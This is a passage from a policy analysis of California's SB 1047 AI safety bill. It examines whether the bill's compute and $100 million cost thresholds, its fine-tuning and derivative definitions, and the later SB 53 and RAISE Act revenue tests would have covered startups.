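| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 6.4×10^25 | $89 million | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | 1.5×10^26 | $208 million | Uncertain |
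| Grok-3 (xAI, 2025) | 4.6×10^26 | $639 million | Yes |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5×10^26 | $694 million | Yes |

GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B were among the most capable models in the world when they came out, and neither reached 40 percent of the compute threshold. A model below that threshold is exempt whatever it cost, so it does not matter that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on older chips at different prices.

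After the writer Ethan Mollick published an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told him that it was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the correction. Anthropic's figures fit the estimate in the table.

GPT-4.5 is less certain because Epoch AI has low confidence in its compute estimate. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from test scores on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is too low by that much, the model is above the threshold. Claude Opus 4 is even harder to classify. Epoch AI calls its estimate speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26. The model would be exempt at the bottom of that range but covered at the top, where its computing power would cost $278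 million with 16-bit training at $2 an hour and $139 million with 8-bit training.

The two Grok models almost certainly exceeded the $100 million threshold. Even if xAI had trained Grok-3 entirely with 8-bit numbers, and the market price had been only $1 an hour, the computing power would have cost about $160 million.

### How many models exceed 10^26 operations

Public estimates put only a few models above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 operations has 33 entries, two of which have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Grok 4, which came later, is a third. Eight other entries have no numerical estimate, but all are from OpenAI or Google, so some of them may also exceed 10^26.

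Younger companies appear much lower on the list. Inflection reported using 10^25 operations to train Inflection-2, a tenth of the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral used about a fifth of the threshold for Mistral Large 2. This is close to what Clark expected in March 2024, when he wrote that many companies had spent more than $10 million on a training run, but that very few in the United States had probably spent $100 million.

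The true number at the end of 2026 is probably higher than three, but nobody outside the leading companies can give it with confidence. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Nobody has published a count of actual models to compare with these projections. A more recent Epoch AI summary estimates that training compute for leading language models grows roughly fivefold a year, but it still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

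The gap may exist partly because developers have put their computing power into other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes large companies spending heavily on experiments to find the best training methods before they commit to a long run. Such a company could spend far more than $100 million on research and still release a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Whether SB 1047 would have covered that model might then depend on how earlier runs were treated, which the bill left open.

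Epoch AI's longer projection is the best evidence for the part of Midha's argument that holds up. In its median scenario, more than 200 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2030, and Epoch AI concludes that a law with a fixed compute threshold would have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. The projection does not include the bill's $100 million cost floor, which would have raised the effective threshold automatically if computing got cheaper. If the market price of an operation fell to a quarter of the 16-bit, $2-an-hour level by 2030, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $35 million, and a model would need about 2.9×10^26 operations to be covered, even before any adjustment for inflation. The cheapest of the 200 models would then not be covered.

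## Whether startups spend $100 million on a training run

The cost floor would have exempted small companies only if they spent $100 million or less on the computing power for a model. On 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener that "even early-stage AI startups have training costs that routinely exceed this threshold". If that were true, the floor would have exempted few of the startups that train their own large models.

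### The evidence in the letter

Andreessen Horowitz wrote that AI startups receive far more investment than other young companies, and that many, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Its source was a Wall Street Journal article by Berber Jin, which Low (2024) reposted in *Investors Are Flooding Into AI Startups Despite Lack Of Profits*. Andreessen Horowitz did not give a training cost for any company.

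Jin wrote about startups with plenty of cash and little revenue. He reported how much they had raised but not what any of them had spent on a training run. The table compares the amounts raised with the bill's cost threshold.

| Startup | Money raised | Share that one $100 million run would use |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | $1.5 billion | 7 percent |
| Imbue | More than $210 million | Just under half |
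| Character AI | $150 million | 67 percent |
| Magic AI | $117 million | 85 percent |

If Magic had spent $100 million of that $117 million on a training run, it would have had $17 million left for salaries, offices, experiments and the computers that serve its customers. A startup can raise more money later, but it has to cover these expenses too, and it usually trains more than one model.

Inflection could have afforded several such runs, but training its best-known model, Inflection-2, cost far less. The run used 10^25 operations, which at $2 per chip-hour comes to about $14 million, or less than 1 percent of what the company had raised. Chips cost more to rent in 2023, when Inflection trained the model, but even at three times that price the run would have cost less than half of the $100 million floor. Jin's article also describes Cognition AI, a startup valued at $2 billion that built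 its product on OpenAI's language models instead of training its own.

Andreessen Horowitz was right that AI startups raise unusually large sums. According to Jin, generative AI companies raised an average of $51 million per funding round in 2023, compared with $8 million for startups in general. But $51 million is only about half of the bill's $100 million threshold. The National Venture Capital Association, a trade group that also opposed the bill, reported that more than 850 California AI startups had raised $31 billion so far in 2024, an average of about $36 million each (NVCA 2024). A few very large rounds pull up these averages, so a typical startup probably raised much less.

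Another part of Andreessen Horowitz's letter makes "routinely" hard to believe. To show that the bill would soon cover more developers, the firm counted at least three models trained with more than 3×10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. (Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used less.) At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7×10^25 operations, nearly twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If early-stage startups had routinely spent that much on a model, some of their models should have been on the list. It is unlikely that many startups had spent more than Meta on a training run and kept it secret.

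SB 1047's $100 million threshold counted only the cost of the computing power used to train one model. The claim that startups spend that much is easier to defend if it covers all training spending over several years, including data, staff and abandoned models, because a handful of startups probably had spent $100 million in that sense.

The firm also used the word "startup" broadly. In a footnote on how much well-funded AI startups spend on computing power, it cited an article about OpenAI's losses. OpenAI was then more than eight years old and had over $1 billion in revenue the year before. If OpenAI counts as a startup, at least one startup was spending close to $100 million on a training run, but it was not an early-stage company.

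### The Y Combinator letter

Six weeks earlier, on 21 June 2024, Y Combinator published its own letter against the bill, addressed to the chairs of two Assembly committees. Y Combinator invests in very young companies, then usually $500,000 each, and about half of those it supported worked on AI. Gardiner and Korte (2024), in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, reported that more than 140 AI startup founders signed the letter. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) put the number at more than 130, while ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* counted over 140 companies rather than founders.

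Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the letter the voice of "Little Tech" and said founders had put it together in less than 48 hours. The signatures are good evidence that many founders were worried, but not that the bill would have covered their companies, since people can sign a letter about a law that does not apply to them.

The signers' objections, as ITPro summarized them, concerned liability for misuse, a threshold that might soon look arbitrary, companies leaving California, the shutdown requirement and vague wording. The summarized objections did not include a claim that the signers spent $100 million on training. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes the complaint that developers "often cannot predict all possible applications of their models", which is about what a covered developer would have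 to do.

The letter's signers did argue, however, that the label "frontier model" could apply to existing software such as Google's search algorithm, and that courts "could easily interpret SB 1047 to apply to even pedestrian software".

The founders were partly right, because the bill's definition of artificial intelligence included any machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", and a search algorithm could well meet that description. But most of the bill's duties applied only to developers of covered models, and ordinary software does not take 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power to train. The cost floor had been in the bill since 5 June, so the claim was wrong whether the founders had read that version or the one of 20 June.

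Wiener replied that the bill did not use the term "frontier model". The term did appear in the name of the Frontier Model Division, which the bill would have created, but no developer's duties depended on the term.

### Wiener's claim that the bill did not cover startups

Wiener answered both firms on 1 July 2024 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that the bill's requirements applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, "i.e., only large labs, not startups". Later in the letter he repeated, without qualification, that the bill did not cover startups.

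He had been more careful ten days earlier, when he told Gardiner and Korte that the bill should not affect *small* startups. The word "small" matters because coverage depended on the model, not the company's age, headcount or revenue. A company of ten people that spent $150 million on a training run of more than 10^26 operations would have had the same duties as Google. Andreessen Horowitz correctly said the bill had "no carve out for startups".

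With "i.e.," Wiener treats a fact about the model as a fact about the company. Very few small companies can pay for a $100 million training run, so the two usually go together, but the bill did not guarantee this. Elsewhere in the letter, he wrote that he had amended the bill to avoid "unintentionally sweeping in startups," which suggests he thought the original wording might have done so.

The phrase "only large labs" has a similar problem. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who pointed out that public and philanthropic organizations and coalitions of researchers also train models. The bill would have covered any such nongovernmental group that trained a large enough model.

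### Young companies with very large budgets

xAI is the clearest counterexample to Wiener's claim. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and it released Grok-3 less than two years later. As the previous section showed, that model almost certainly exceeded both limits. xAI was a startup by age, but it had raised about $12 billion in 2024 alone, so it was not small.

Other young companies with public estimates were below the bill's thresholds or close to them. Anthropic, founded in 2021, may have exceeded both with Claude Opus 4. Mistral, also funded by Andreessen Horowitz, was founded in 2023 and had raised roughly $1 billion by mid-2024. Training its Mistral Large 2 model took about a fifth of the threshold amount of compute, which would cost $28 million at $2 per chip-hour.

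The hardest cases for Wiener are companies with few employees and a great deal of money. McIntyre (2026), in *Billion-Dollar AI Unicorns With No Revenue or Products*, describes a group of startups that some people call "neolabs", which put long-term research ahead of selling products. Three companies of this general kind show how much they can raise:

- Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees, and planned to spend part of it on computing power.
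- Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025, a few months after its launch.
- Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to train leading open-weight models, with a staff of about 60.

Any of these companies could have paid for a $100 million run, so a company with ten employees could have become a covered developer, although Wiener's wording ruled that out. This does not show that any of them did pay for such a run, for the same reason that Jin's figures do not support Andreessen Horowitz's claim.

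Whether such a company is "small" depends on whether size is measured by headcount or funding. Safe Superintelligence was small by headcount, and Reflection AI arguably was too. But each of the three had raised more than 25 times the $36 million average in the venture capital association's figures. Public compute estimates do not identify any company small by both measures that trained a covered model.

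Andreessen Horowitz also argued that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups would need expensive outside counsel. For a startup about to spend more than $100 million on one training run, legal fees would be a modest part of the budget. Staff time could be a more serious problem, because in a company of ten, one person might spend a large part of the year writing a safety protocol and preparing for an annual audit.

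### How later laws used company size

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dealt with this problem by adding a test of the company's revenue. When the bill reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, it applied to anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost. The committee's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes an amendment that limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The stated purpose was "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The staff noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal.

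By September, legislators had raised the figure to $500 million and divided developers into two groups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a second hearing on 11 September. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

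A large frontier developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. Other frontier developers have far fewer duties. When they release a model, they must publish basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblower protections.

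The $500 million includes the revenue of affiliates. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines affiliates as entities that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same controlling owner. A large technology company therefore cannot avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with legislators. Those changes, made in 2026, brought the act close to SB 53 and replaced the spending test with a revenue test of $500 million.

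The table applies these tests to four hypothetical companies that have each trained only one large model. The amended RAISE Act sets the same revenue threshold as SB 53 for its main duties.

| Company | SB 1047, enrolled text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue; 1.1×10^26 operations for $150 million | Covered | Lighter duties | Covered |
| $20 million revenue; 1.1×10^26 operations for $65 million | Not covered | Lighter duties | Not covered |
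| $600 million revenue; 1.1×10^26 operations for $65 million | Not covered | Heavier duties | Not covered |
| $20 million revenue; 2×10^24 operations for $3 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A revenue test helps the company in the first row, which, like many neolabs, has rich investors and no customers. SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on such a company, whereas SB 53 requires much less of it until its revenue passes $500 million.

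A cost floor exempts the company in the second row, which can perform more than 10^26 operations cheaply. SB 53 has no cost floor, so as computing gets cheaper, its lighter duties could apply to startups that SB 1047 would not have covered. The company in the fourth row is by far the most like an ordinary startup, and all three laws exempt it because its model is too small.

A revenue test can miss dangerous models, because a model's dangers do not depend on its developer's sales. The July version of SB 53 therefore required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if developers with fewer resources might pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but the Attorney General could not add them to the law without new legislation. The September version assigned the review of the definitions to the California Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes.

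## Companies that fine-tune or build on someone else's model

Most AI startups adapt a model that another company trained, or build a product around it, rather than train a large model from scratch, so the $100 million floor does not settle whether SB 1047 would have covered them. In its letter of 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" and that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. The firm added that this "sweeps in startups", particularly those that rely on open-source models.

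The 3 July version of the bill was in print at the time. The first claim is correct about that version's wording on cost but omits a compute threshold that very few companies could have reached. The second claim is wrong under both the July and enrolled versions.

### Fine-tuning "regardless of training costs"

The July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. It covered a model "created by fine-tuning a covered model" if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations. If computing had become so cheap that 3×10^25 operations cost $1 million, a company that spent that much on fine-tuning could have become a developer under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz was right about this, and Wiener was wrong when he told the firm that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

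In 2024, however, a startup would have had to spend tens of millions of dollars on fine-tuning alone to use that much computing. With 16-bit training at $2 per chip-hour, 3×10^25 operations cost about $42 million, which is more than the average California AI startup had raised so far in 2024. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve that to $21 million. At the H100 prices recorded between early 2024 and October 2026, the cost ranges from $18 million to $74 million.

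The starting model also had to be a covered model, and as far as the public knew in August, nobody had yet trained one. That would have changed as laboratories trained larger models, so the clause could have applied later. But it did not apply to cheap fine-tuning, although the phrase "regardless of training costs" suggests that it did.

Brookings cited the firm's sentence as an example of misrepresentation and wrote that it came from "misconstruing the bill's definition of 'developer'". That criticism is unfair to that sentence. The bill did include a $10 million floor for fine-tuning by late September, as the commentary says, but the commentary does not mention that legislators added the floor after the firm sent its letter. Under the July definition, fine-tuning a model with a "sufficient quantity of computing power" was enough to make someone a developer, and the definition did not mention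 cost. The criticism fits the letter's second claim much better, but the commentary does not quote that claim.

Some of the bill's supporters made the opposite mistake and left out fine-tuning. Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in a press release that the bill would cover only the most powerful systems, "costing over $100 million to train". Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote at the start of their analysis that the requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train", but explained the fine-tuning threshold later.

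These statements don't show how much a company could spend before it had duties. Under the July text, a company fine-tuning a covered model could spend about $42 million, at $2 per chip-hour. The statements are defensible as descriptions of models, because a covered model has already cost more than $100 million before anyone fine-tunes it, so the total cost of the finished model is above that figure too.

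### What the $10 million floor changed

The floor for fine-tuning was added to the printed bill on 19 August, 17 days after the letter. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the floor was meant to further protect the open-source ecosystem. He wrote that a person who used less than $10 million of compute to fine-tune a covered model would not be a developer and would have no obligations.

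To be covered, a fine-tuning run had to use at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At 2024 prices the $10 million floor made no difference, because any run that large already cost far more. The floor would have exempted a run of exactly 3×10^25 operations only if an H100 rented for $0.48 an hour or less, or $0.96 with 8-bit training. It would have protected against later changes, such as the state agency lowering the compute threshold.

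The enrolled text's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning also addressed the strongest part of Andreessen Horowitz's argument about the future. Citing Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, the firm predicted that the bill would cover startups as computing got cheaper. The $100 million floor already met this objection for models trained from scratch, but the July text had no such protection for fine-tuning. If the price of a computing operation halved every two years, a $42 million fine-tuning run would cost about $10 million after four years and $5 million after six. The company that paid for it would still be a developer under the July text, but the enrolled text would exempt it once the cost fell to $10 million.

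A second August change concerned models that several companies fine-tune in turn. The next user of an open-weight model may not know about earlier fine-tuning. Suppose one company uses 2×10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model and publishes the result, and a startup then adds 1.5×10^25 of its own. Their combined 3.5×10^25 is above the threshold. Calvin explains in his overview that a person has obligations only after reaching the threshold on their own, so neither company would be a developer. The enrolled definition supports this reading because it depends on how much compute the person performing the fine-tuning uses. Calvin added that existing legal standards would stop companies from splitting a run between them to evade the law.

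The bill's text is less clear about a company that repeatedly updates the same model. If the company fine-tunes a covered model every month and each run continues from the last, the natural reading is that its own runs add up. Spending $500,000 a month, it would pass the $10 million threshold during its second year, but at $2 per chip-hour it would take almost seven years to reach 3×10^25 operations.

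### Three models that were not fine-tunes

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the fine-tuning clause would soon cover many startups, and as evidence listed three models above 3×10^25 operations: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. But Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these models from scratch, so the fine-tuning clause didn't cover them. The threshold for models trained from scratch was 10^26 operations.

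The forecast repeats the mistake. The firm noted that the compute used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year and concluded that the number of models covered by the law would "likely at least triple within the year", but it gave no starting number. That rate also describes the increasing size of training runs, while the forecast depended on how many companies would spend tens of millions of dollars fine-tuning a covered model. The letter contains no figures on that.

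The firm also cited an increase in models using more than 10^23 operations, from fewer than 10 in 2021 to more than 40 in 2023. The fine-tuning threshold was 300 times higher than 10^23 operations. Many startups can afford a run of 10^23 operations, which costs about $139,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so the increase is weak evidence about who would reach the threshold.

### Who had duties when someone modified a model

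The second claim rests on the term "covered model derivative". In the July text, this meant a copy of a covered model that was unmodified, fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, modified in some way other than fine-tuning, or combined with other software. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the definition set no minimum for compute or spending, and concluded that anyone who made a derivative would be subject to the law.

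SB 1047 placed duties on developers, not on everyone who made a derivative of a covered model. A startup that connected a covered model to a search tool would have made a derivative, however little it spent. But modifying a covered model made a startup a developer only if it fine-tuned the model above the threshold. The July text's list of unlawful acts includes only acts by developers and by operators of computing clusters, so a startup that was neither could not have broken the rules on derivatives.

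The first item in the definition, an unmodified copy, also counts against the firm's reading. If having a derivative were enough to bring someone under the law, everyone who downloaded a covered model would have needed a safety protocol and an auditor, even if they changed nothing.

The table shows how the July definitions apply to a startup that starts with another company's covered model.

| What the startup does | What the result is | Who has the developer's duties |
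|---|---|---|
| Pays for access and writes instructions for the model | The original covered model | The original developer |
| Downloads the model and runs it unchanged | A derivative | The original developer |
| Connects its copy to a search tool or customer database | A derivative | The original developer |
| Fine-tunes its copy with less than 3×10^25 operations | A derivative | The original developer |
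| Fine-tunes its copy with more than 3×10^25 operations | A new covered model | The startup, for the new model |

The enrolled text gives the same answers, except that the startup in the last row must also spend more than $10 million. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, written by supporters, says that the bill created no obligations for anyone except developers and computing cluster operators, apart from a rule that protected whistleblowers at a developer's contractors and subcontractors. Ordinary negligence law would still have applied to a startup working with a derivative, as it would have without SB 1047.

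### Why the bill mentioned derivatives at all

Legislators included derivatives to make the original developer plan for what other people might do with its model. Under the July text, a developer's safety protocol had to identify tests for both the model and its derivatives, and the developer had to use reasonable safeguards to prevent either from causing a critical harm. At the threshold of 3×10^25 operations, responsibility "switches over" to the party that fine-tuned the model, as staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it.

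The staff worried that this point was too high for the original developer, and doubted that anyone could guarantee a model would stay safe through that much further training. OpenAI had reported that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 65 million times as many tokens (13 trillion), according to leaked figures that the staff cited and thought were roughly right. A tiny amount of fine-tuning could therefore alter a model, yet the original developer would remain responsible until someone had used nearly a third of the compute needed to train a covered model.

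This is the opposite of the problem Andreessen Horowitz described. A high threshold protects startups that fine-tune models but leaves the original developer responsible for more of their changes. Lowering it would shift some of that responsibility to smaller companies. NVCA, another investor group opposed to the bill, objected to the original developer's burden. In its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), it complained that developers would have to certify that a model was free of hazards before fine-tuning, "even if someone removes all the protections" they had added.

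The two objections are not strictly contradictory, since a law could place duties on both parties. But the venture capital association was right that the original developer would have to deal with other people's modifications. It exaggerated the standard, because the July text required only "reasonable assurance". The August amendments replaced this with "reasonable care" and excluded harms that the developer's own conduct had not caused or materially enabled. Even so, a developer that published its weights had reason to worry about what strangers would do with them. If it had withheld them, that might have indirectly affected startups.

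Earlier versions of the bill were even more favorable to companies that fine-tuned. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a LessWrong forum post about one of them, says people who are only fine-tuning a model "don't need to worry at all", but criticizes the bill for having no reasonable way to distinguish a derivative from a new model. Brookings described the same gap in the 16 May text, which let a company alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over any liability.

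Legislators first tried to close this gap with a percentage. Under the June wording that thezvi quotes, a model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold would have been 2.5×10^25, close to the fixed figure that replaced the percentage on 20 June. For a model trained with 4×10^26, it would have been 10^26. The fixed figure is easier to use because a company can measure its own fine-tuning but often can't find out how much compute went into someone else's model.

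### A drafting problem in the enrolled text

The August amendments made the definition of a derivative harder to read. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner (2024) had summarized the July version as including copies fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations. The California Legislature's enrolled text kept that limit but added the new dollar amount, so that a fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the fine-tuning used compute "not exceeding" 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million.

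Read literally, this clause includes only fine-tuning below the compute threshold and above the cost floor. At $2 per chip-hour, such runs would cost between $10 million and about $42 million. A $50,000 fine-tune would be neither a new covered model nor a derivative under this clause. It might become a derivative under a separate clause once someone combined it with other software.

Legislators almost certainly did not intend this. They probably copied the cost condition from the definition of a covered model, where it excludes small runs, into the definition of a derivative, where it has the opposite effect. Read literally, the definition would leave out the cheap modifications that most needed attention. Brookings noted that a committed person could remove the safeguards from the leading open-weight models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

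Law firms summarized the clause differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeats its wording without comment. Pillsbury lists fine-tuned models as derivatives and mentions no cost condition. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, defines a fine-tuned derivative as one that used *at least* 3×10^25 operations, which reverses the bill's text and describes a new covered model instead. The supporters' summary avoids the problem by defining a derivative as any copy or modified version.

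A court would have had good reasons to reject the literal reading. The bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. It also required a developer's protocol to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", which it defined to include fine-tuning of any size. But the disputed wording appears twice in the definition, and the California Legislature left it unchanged between the 22 August text and the enrolled version. If Newsom had signed the bill, legislators would probably have needed to correct the wording.

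The mistake would have changed very little for a startup. Whether its $50,000 fine-tune counts as a derivative affects how much the original developer has to plan for. It does not make the startup a developer, because the definition of "developer" requires fine-tuning above the amounts in the definition of a covered model. The derivative clause does not show that cheap fine-tuning was covered, because its literal wording leaves cheap fine-tuning out and it gives no duties to the person who does it.

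### Four fine-tuning runs

The table applies both texts to four cases, again with 16-bit training at $2 per chip-hour.

| Fine-tuning run | Approximate operations | Developer under the 3 July text? | Developer under the enrolled text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000, on a covered model | 3.6×10^22 | No | No |
| $8 million, on a covered model | 5.8×10^24 | No | No |
| $60 million, on a covered model | 4.3×10^25 | Yes | Yes |
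| Any amount, on a model that is not covered | Any | Not through fine-tuning | Not through fine-tuning |

The first case, in which a company spends $50,000 to fine-tune a covered model on court judgments, is the closest to what an ordinary startup does. The company uses about 0.1 percent of the threshold amount of compute, so it would not count as a developer under any plausible estimate of rental prices or chip efficiency.

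The $8 million run is at 80 percent of the cost floor but only 19 percent of the compute threshold. Under the July text, only the compute threshold would have kept this company exempt, and a state office could have lowered that threshold starting in 2027. Under the enrolled text, the company would have stayed exempt whatever the agency did, as long as the run cost no more than $10 million.

The company in the third case would have had all of a developer's duties, starting before it began fine-tuning. Its maximum penalty for a first violation is less clear, because the bill sets it at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power "used to train the covered model". The maximum would be $6 million if only the fine-tuning counts, or $21 million if the original training also counts and cost $150 million.

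The original developer would still have had some responsibility in that case. Its own protocol would have had to address whether someone could use its model to create another covered model that might cause a critical harm.

A $60 million budget does not always buy enough compute to reach the threshold. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the average for completed rentals in October 2026, it buys about 3.2×10^25 operations, just above the threshold. At the $3.28 that the trading platform Ornn reported a month earlier, it buys 2.6×10^25, and the company would not be a developer under the bill. When compute prices rise, companies can therefore spend more on fine-tuning before they become developers.

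The fourth case covers most of the open-weight models that startups were using in 2024. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained *covered* model, or a derivative of one. Llama 3.1 405B was not a covered model, because its original training used less than 40 percent of the 10^26 threshold. Training it further was therefore not "fine-tuning" under the bill, and neither the 3×10^25 threshold nor the $10 million floor applied.

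Extremely large runs are an exception. A company that took an uncovered model and trained it further with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million, would probably have met the test for training from scratch. It is less clear whether the bill would have covered a company that reached 10^26 only by counting the compute someone else used on the base model. A company starting from Llama 3.1 405B, for example, would have had to add about 6×10^25 operations, at a cost of about $86 million. The enrolled text does not specify whether Meta's share counts. The rule that a fine-tuner counts only its own work suggests that it should not, but that rule concerns a different clause. This uncertainty could have affected only companies with very large budgets.

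A startup would also have needed to know whether its base model was covered. This would have been fairly easy to check under the enrolled text, which required the developer of a covered model to publish a redacted copy of its safety protocol. Under the July text, the developer sent the protocol to the Frontier Model Division instead. A startup could still have been unsure about a foreign model whose developer ignored the law, but this would have mattered only if the startup planned to spend more than $10 million.

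### Reinforcement learning on open-weight models

When legislators wrote these definitions, people usually thought of fine-tuning as a small final step. Reinforcement learning can make it much larger. A model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a math problem or writing software. A grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In 2025 and 2026, developers used reinforcement learning heavily to improve models at reasoning and multi-step work, and a company can apply it to an open-weight model that someone else trained.

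Reinforcement learning on a covered model would probably have counted as fine-tuning. The enrolled bill's definition has two parts, adjusting the model's weights and "exposing it to additional data". Reinforcement learning plainly adjusts the weights. It probably also exposes the model to additional data, because the tasks and scores are new information and the model's attempts did not exist before the run. A company might argue that the model learns largely from its own attempts rather than from additional data, but the definition does not require a human to have written the data.

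It is less certain how much of the computing power counts. A reinforcement-learning run uses compute both to generate attempts and to adjust the weights. If a run uses 4×10^25 operations, three quarters of them to generate attempts, it is above the threshold if everything counts but well below it, at 10^25, if only the adjustments count. Counting everything is the more natural reading, because generating attempts is part of the training and the bill refers to the computing power used in "fine-tuning a covered model". But the bill does not address this point, or whether compute used to generate training data for a new model counts.

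This would matter only for extremely large runs. At $2.74 per chip-hour, 3×10^25 operations cost about $57 million with 16-bit training and $29 million with 8-bit training. A run of that size uses about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek reported for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3. A well-funded new AI lab could pay for it, but an ordinary startup could not. Few developers publish how much compute they use, so outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has done a run this large on another company's open-weight model.

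Even then, whether the fine-tuning clause applied could depend on the base model. DeepSeek-V3, Olmo 3 Think 32B and Llama 3.1 405B were all below the threshold for a covered model, so a company could have spent $60 million on reinforcement learning with any of them without becoming a developer under the clause. It would have become one only if it did the same work on an open-weight model that had cost more than $100 million to train. A startup that spent $5 million would have been exempt with either kind of base model, however a court counted the operations.

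## Whether a state agency could lower the thresholds

A startup exempt under the 2024 figures might later have lost its exemption. Versions of the bill from 20 June 2024 onward allowed a state body to replace both compute thresholds (10^26 operations for initial training and 3×10^25 for fine-tuning) by regulation, starting in 2027. The effect on a small company depends on which figures the state body could not change.

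### The Frontier Model Division's first powers

The February text would have created the Frontier Model Division inside California's Department of Technology, but gave it no stated power to decide which developers had duties under the bill. The Division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, set up accreditation for outside certifiers and charged fees to cover its costs. It could have made the duties heavier by issuing safety guidance, because developers of covered models without a safety determination would have had to "implement all covered guidance", including the Division's. The vaguest part of the definition of a covered model, "similar performance", was left to industry practice and standards bodies.

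By 8 April, the California Legislature had dropped the reference to standards bodies and relied on benchmarks in common use. The 16 April text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) added a requirement that the Division issue guidance by 1 July 2026 on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" for determining whether a model was covered. The Division had to consider how much compute developers had used to train covered models with and without hazardous capabilities, allowing a margin for safety, and to look at similar thresholds in federal law. It then had to review the guidance at least every two years.

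Guidance could not have replaced the figure of 10^26, which was in the bill itself. But the performance clause had no figure of its own. Suppose the Division had advised in 2026 that 10^25 operations were now enough to match a 2024 model of 10^26. The bill did not make this guidance binding, so a court could have disagreed, but a cautious lawyer would hardly have told a client to ignore it. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the bill had no cost floor that spring. The Division could thus have lowered the threshold in practice without any power to amend it. (It could also have helped small developers by naming the benchmarks that counted.)

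On 5 June, the California Legislature narrowed this task from "technical thresholds and benchmarks" to "information relevant to determining" coverage. The same amendment deleted the performance clause and added the $100 million floor, so the Division had little left to interpret except how to calculate an average cloud price. For the next two weeks, no state office could have changed who was covered.

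### The 20 June amendment

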